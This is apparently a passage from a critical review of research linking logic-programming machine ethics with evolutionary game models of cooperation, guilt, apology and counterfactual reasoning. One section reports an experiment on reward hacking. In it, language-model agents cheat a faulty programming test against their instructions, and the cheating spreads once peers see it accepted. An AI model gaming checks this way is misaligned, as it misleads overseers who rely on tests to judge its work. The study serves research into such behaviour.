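Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, apply the results to software agents that act on people's behalf. Agents that could only take revenge would keep shutting each other out, and their users would have to settle the disputes.

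### Agreements in groups

In a public goods game, group members can contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally, so those who contribute nothing do better than those who contribute. If some people refuse to commit, the proposer can call off the project, but this also punishes everyone who was willing. Han and Pereira report that limiting the benefits of those who refuse leads to higher contributions, especially in large groups and when the project is valuable, even if the restriction is quite expensive.

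In another version, the project goes ahead if enough members commit. The best minimum number of commitments rises as cooperation becomes harder to sustain and agreements become more expensive. An outside institution that arranges the agreements does better than individual proposers, because members no longer have to wait for someone else to pay.

### Guilt

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues studied guilt as a penalty that agents impose on themselves. As Han and Pereira describe the model, each agent counts its own transgressions. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent penalises itself and changes its behaviour. If agents do this regardless of how their partners behave, agents without guilt take over because they avoid the penalty. Cooperation can spread if agents relieve their guilt in this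 way only when a defecting partner does so too.

Whether unconditional guilt fails depends on which agents interact. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, found that both kinds of guilt can evolve when agents interact within a network, because guilt-prone agents form clusters that protect them from exploiters.

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, modelled guilt separately and without prior commitments. Their guilt-prone player cooperates, apologises for mistakes and forgives partners who apologise, but permanently stops cooperating with anyone who defects without apologising convincingly. Fakers always defect and then apologise, and each apology convinces the partner with probability p.

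Guilt-prone players could resist fakers under many conditions, particularly in long relationships. This fits the point that the risk of losing a good partner can be enough to deter cheats, even without a commitment.

Rosenstock and O'Connor also qualify the claim that apologies must be costly. In games averaging 20 rounds with a 1% error rate, they measured how many starting populations ended up entirely guilt-prone. When fakers convinced their partners 95% of the time, this happened most often with an apology cost of 0.4, compared with a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation. At 90%, it happened most often with a cost of 0.2. When fakers were less convincing than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve. Unconditional defection is stable in every version of the model, so guilt does not spread from every starting population.

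## Can the two realms be joined?

Pereira and Saptawijaya do not set out their case for joining the realms step by step, but it depends on four premises:

1. Cognitive abilities raise cooperation in populations.
2. Logic programming can supply such abilities, so that agents choose their own rules instead of acting from a fixed set.
3. Findings about small groups of agents also hold for evolving populations, and vice versa.
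4. What emerges in these populations deserves the name of morality.

### Counterfactual thinkers in a population

The commitment and apology models support the premise that cognitive abilities raise cooperation, at least for some costs and payoffs. But in most of these models the ability is a fixed rule, so a proposer always proposes without considering whether it should.

Pereira later studied counterfactual thinking, an ability closer to reasoning. In *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, Pereira and Santos (2019) mixed players who imitate others with players who ask what they would have earned by choosing differently. A few counterfactual thinkers were enough to make a population highly cooperative in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits players only if enough of them do it. They made little difference in games that required no coordination.

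Fernandes, Santos and Paiva (2024) examined this result more closely in *Counterfactual Thinking in Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation*. In their main example, players form groups of ten and each can contribute 1. If at least six contribute, the total is multiplied by 8.5 and shared among all ten. With six contributors, everyone receives 5.1, so each contributor gains 4.1. With only five, nobody receives anything and the contributors lose their contributions.

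Imitators and counterfactual thinkers compare almost the same payoffs in this model, because payoffs are averaged over many randomly formed groups and one player's change of strategy hardly affects them in a large population. But an imitator can adopt only a strategy that someone else already uses. Unlike an imitator, a counterfactual thinker can therefore become the first contributor when nobody contributes.

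Accurate reasoning would not lead anyone to contribute alone, because a lone contributor loses 1 and gains nothing. The counterfactual thinkers in this example nevertheless start contributing with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, because the researchers made them respond only weakly to differences in payoff. These mistakes can produce enough contributors to make contributing worthwhile, and the imitators then start contributing too. Players who experimented at random often enough might have the same effect, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning itself raises cooperation.

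Fernandes and colleagues also varied how often players used counterfactual thinking instead of imitation. As counterfactual thinking became more common, cooperation rose steeply, peaked and then declined, and their formulas suggest why. Leaving aside random changes of strategy, a large population of imitators that already had enough contributors would settle at about 84% contributing. A population of counterfactual thinkers would settle at about 65%, because the imprecision that makes some players start contributing makes others stop.

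The effect also depended on the game's multiplier. Counterfactual thinking helped most reliably when the multiplier was so low that cooperation would otherwise have failed. It mostly did harm when the multiplier exceeded the group size, so that each contribution returned more to the contributor than they put in once enough players took part. In a second model, where each player kept the same way of learning throughout, overall cooperation was highest when counterfactual thinkers were a small minority. However, counterfactual thinkers themselves cooperated less when they were few than when they were numerous.

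A population can even cooperate more because its members misunderstand their situation. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev and Montrey (2014) simulated agents who played the Prisoner's Dilemma with three neighbours each and acted on their own perception of the payoffs. The agents evolved false perceptions that helped them cooperate, and their actions were rational given those perceptions though irrational given the real payoffs. An agent that represented the game correctly in a logic program would conclude that defecting has the higher payoff, and would need another reason to cooperate.

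### What logic programs would add

In the Vienna chapter, Saptawijaya and Pereira expect that agents equipped with logic programming will choose their rules of behaviour as they go. Such agents could form hypotheses, look ahead to consequences, take past encounters into account and fine-tune their strategies. The 2015 chapter repeats this expectation and notes a limit of existing population models, in which a player can swap its strategy for a better one but cannot build parts of another strategy into its own.

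Neither chapter reports an experiment in which agents that reason by logic programming evolve in a population, and Pereira and colleagues still treated the two lines of work separately in 2021. Danielson's Prolog players come closer, but they only had to examine each other's strategies, a much narrower task than judging a moral dilemma.

There is a partial technical link in intention recognition. The early population models used a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic influences, to combine a partner's current signals with the trust built up in earlier rounds. Pereira and Han had also used the Evolution Prospection Agent, the system behind the uncertain trolley cases, to recognise intentions. A logic program could therefore probably do the recogniser's job. It is less clear that this would carry moral reasoning into the population, because the two realms use the same words for different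 questions:

| | Logic programs | Population models |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention** | Was the harm a means to the goal? | Will this partner cooperate in the next round? |
| **Counterfactual** | Would the five have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man? | Would the player have earned more with the other strategy? |

A partner may intend to cooperate for good or bad reasons, and the recogniser only has to predict the move. The doctrine of double effect concerns the role a harm plays in someone's plan, and correctly predicting their next move does not reveal that role.

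Counterfactuals offer a better starting point. In both realms the agent imagines one fact changed, holds the rest fixed and works out what follows, so one program could in principle answer both questions. However, the agents would use the answers differently. The agent in the trolley case rejects an action because the harm was necessary to the goal, even if the action would save more lives, while the player in the stag hunt tends to switch to whichever action would have given a higher payoff.

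An experiment that joined the realms would therefore have to include agents that sometimes refuse a profitable strategy on moral grounds. Other players might copy the less scrupulous agents, and the moral constraint would then disappear from the population. Its survival or disappearance would be a finding about morality, and neither side's existing results show which to expect.

People may not use counterfactuals in the way either model assumes. *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* reports results from the psychologists Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori, who studied people who had played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt or Chicken. When these players imagined a different outcome, they imagined the other player deciding differently. But counterfactual thinkers in the population models change only their own decision.

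Reception of the 2016 book also favoured the individual side. Welsh (2016), in *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics*, wrote that the book "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market". He predicted that future robot scholars would give it a prominent place in the early history of their own ethical systems.

### From one learner to a population

Pereira and Saptawijaya report that, in a broad class of situations, findings about how a population changes when its members copy one another also apply to how a single agent learns from experience, and vice versa. Their sources include a 1997 paper by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*.

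A simple case shows the connection. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The replicator equation, the standard description of how strategies spread, gives the rate at which x changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Now let x be the probability that one player cooperates, and suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After cooperating and earning u, the player raises x by u(1 − x). After defecting and earning u, the player lowers x by ux. Since the player cooperates with probability x and defects with probability 1 − x, the expected change after one game is:

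x(1 − x)f_C − (1 − x)x f_D = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

On average, the individual learner moves in the same direction as the population and at a corresponding rate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both drift towards defection.

The match depends on how agents learn. Fernandes and colleagues note that imitation approaches the replicator equation as the population grows. Counterfactual thinkers behave differently because they don't need anyone to copy. When nobody cooperates (x = 0), the replicator equation allows no change, but counterfactual thinkers can still start cooperating. An agent that worked out its own rules by abduction would resemble them in this respect. The mathematical link is therefore strongest for imitators, which are unlike the agents Pereira and Saptawijaya want to introduce.

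Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that they do not know which cognitive abilities and circumstances allow results to carry over between the two realms. For human morality, however, they answer with "a resounding 'Yes'". They argue that morality involves both groups and populations, that it requires cognition, and that genes and culture shaped it together. These are good reasons to study the two levels together, but they do not show that a result from a model of one level will hold in a model of the other.

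Recent experiments with AI agents show that such an inference can fail badly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents run by language models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

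When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents using the same model in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the difference came from learning how the check worked. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat.

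Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheat in each network, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

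Vaid used only programming tasks with a faulty test, planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and ran most of them on a single model. Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The study does not test the bridge directly, because its agents were not logic programs and Vaid did not model evolution. It does show that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. It also counts against assuming that agents able to reason will develop better norms together, since agents often said they copied an earlier cheat because it had been accepted.

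Logic programming might have an advantage here. An agent with a strict constraint against writing code for particular tests would obey it whatever its teammates did, provided it recognised such code as a violation. That advantage would shrink if agents could adopt rules from successful neighbours, which Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest as a direction for future work.

### Whether the result is morality

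Pereira and Saptawijaya start from a demanding definition of morality, as the ability to act solely on reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. They add that morality could be redefined to include how individuals and populations influence each other. Under the original definition, a commitment proposer with a fixed strategy is not a moral agent, however much it cooperates.

Saptawijaya and Pereira connect machines with human morality through functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, whatever material carries out that role. They describe morality as a pattern or function that emerges from relations among individuals. Pereira also appeals to functionalism in *Machine Ethics*. Functionalism answers the objection that machines are made of the wrong material to be moral, but it does not show that cooperation in a game plays the role that morality plays among people,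 who also give reasons, criticise each other's conduct and sometimes refuse to cooperate.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also draw support from human evolution, relying mainly on two authors. Nicolas Baumard holds that morality arose because people came to depend more on mutual help and had to attract partners. Those who treated others fairly were better partners. He attributes morality to this growing cooperation rather than to new ways of punishing free-riders.

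Christopher Boehm gives punishment a much larger role. In his account, bands of armed hunters punished members who bullied or cheated. People who could restrain themselves, out of fear or because they had absorbed the group's rules, left more descendants. Over generations this produced a conscience, which Boehm holds was the beginning of morality.

The two accounts conflict on whether punishment helped to start morality. Pereira and Saptawijaya list Boehm's 1999 book among the theories that Baumard opposes, then build on Boehm's 2012 book without reconciling the two accounts. One could try to reconcile them by using the need for partners to explain the sense of fairness, and group punishment to explain self-restraint. Boehm describes the earliest group control as not yet moral, which leaves room for fairness to have another source. But then neither account would explain the origin of morality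 as a whole.

The population models contain elements of both partner choice and punishment. Proposers refuse to play with open defectors, which resembles Baumard's choice of partners, and they collect compensation from fake committers, which resembles punishment. Without compensation the fake committers would win, so refusing partners is not enough in that model. Krellner and Han's reputation model comes closer to Baumard, since its players rely on choosing partners instead. These games have no equivalent of the bullies, whom Boehm considered more dangerous free-riders than cheats because they took what they wanted. Pereira and Saptawijaya point out that mathematical models of altruism had not yet included bullies.

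Groups can cooperate in wrongdoing, and even a correct account of how cooperation arose would not answer that objection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, two guilty suspects cooperate by concealing their crime. Pereira and colleagues mention "honour amongst thieves" as a way for such partners to do better over repeated games, and they cite organised crime as a setting in which defectors may punish cooperators. A price-fixing cartel could use commitments and compensation just as a charity could, and both would count as successes in the models because the payoffs include only the players.

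A defender could reply that the game should include everyone affected. If the cartel's customers were also players, its agreement would no longer look like a gain for all. This is a reasonable way to improve the models, but the researcher then has to decide whose losses count before the simulation starts. That is a moral decision that does not emerge from the simulated population.

As with Danielson's moral robots, explaining why a strategy succeeds does not justify it. Revenge spread in the repeated games that lacked apology, but that does not make revenge right. In other work, Pereira and colleagues recognise a similar problem when they reject consensus as a reliable guide to what is right. They prefer evolutionary models because these can be used to explore outcomes that no existing society has reached, but those outcomes would need justifying too.

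Pereira and Saptawijaya could best reply by drawing on the contractualist side of their work. They think morality reconciles people's interests on fair terms. If a norm benefits everyone and nobody could reasonably reject it, that gives people a reason to follow it and also explains why it lasts. Some cooperative outcomes in the models may meet this standard, but others may not, such as those where proposers carry the whole burden of agreements that also benefit free-riders. A norm based on mutual advantage may also neglect people who have nothing to offer in return.

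Agents that can reason about what others could reasonably reject might tell these cases apart, which is the strongest argument for joining the realms. Joining them would also require defining "improved" morals more clearly than as a higher rate of cooperation, because such agents would sometimes have to refuse to cooperate.
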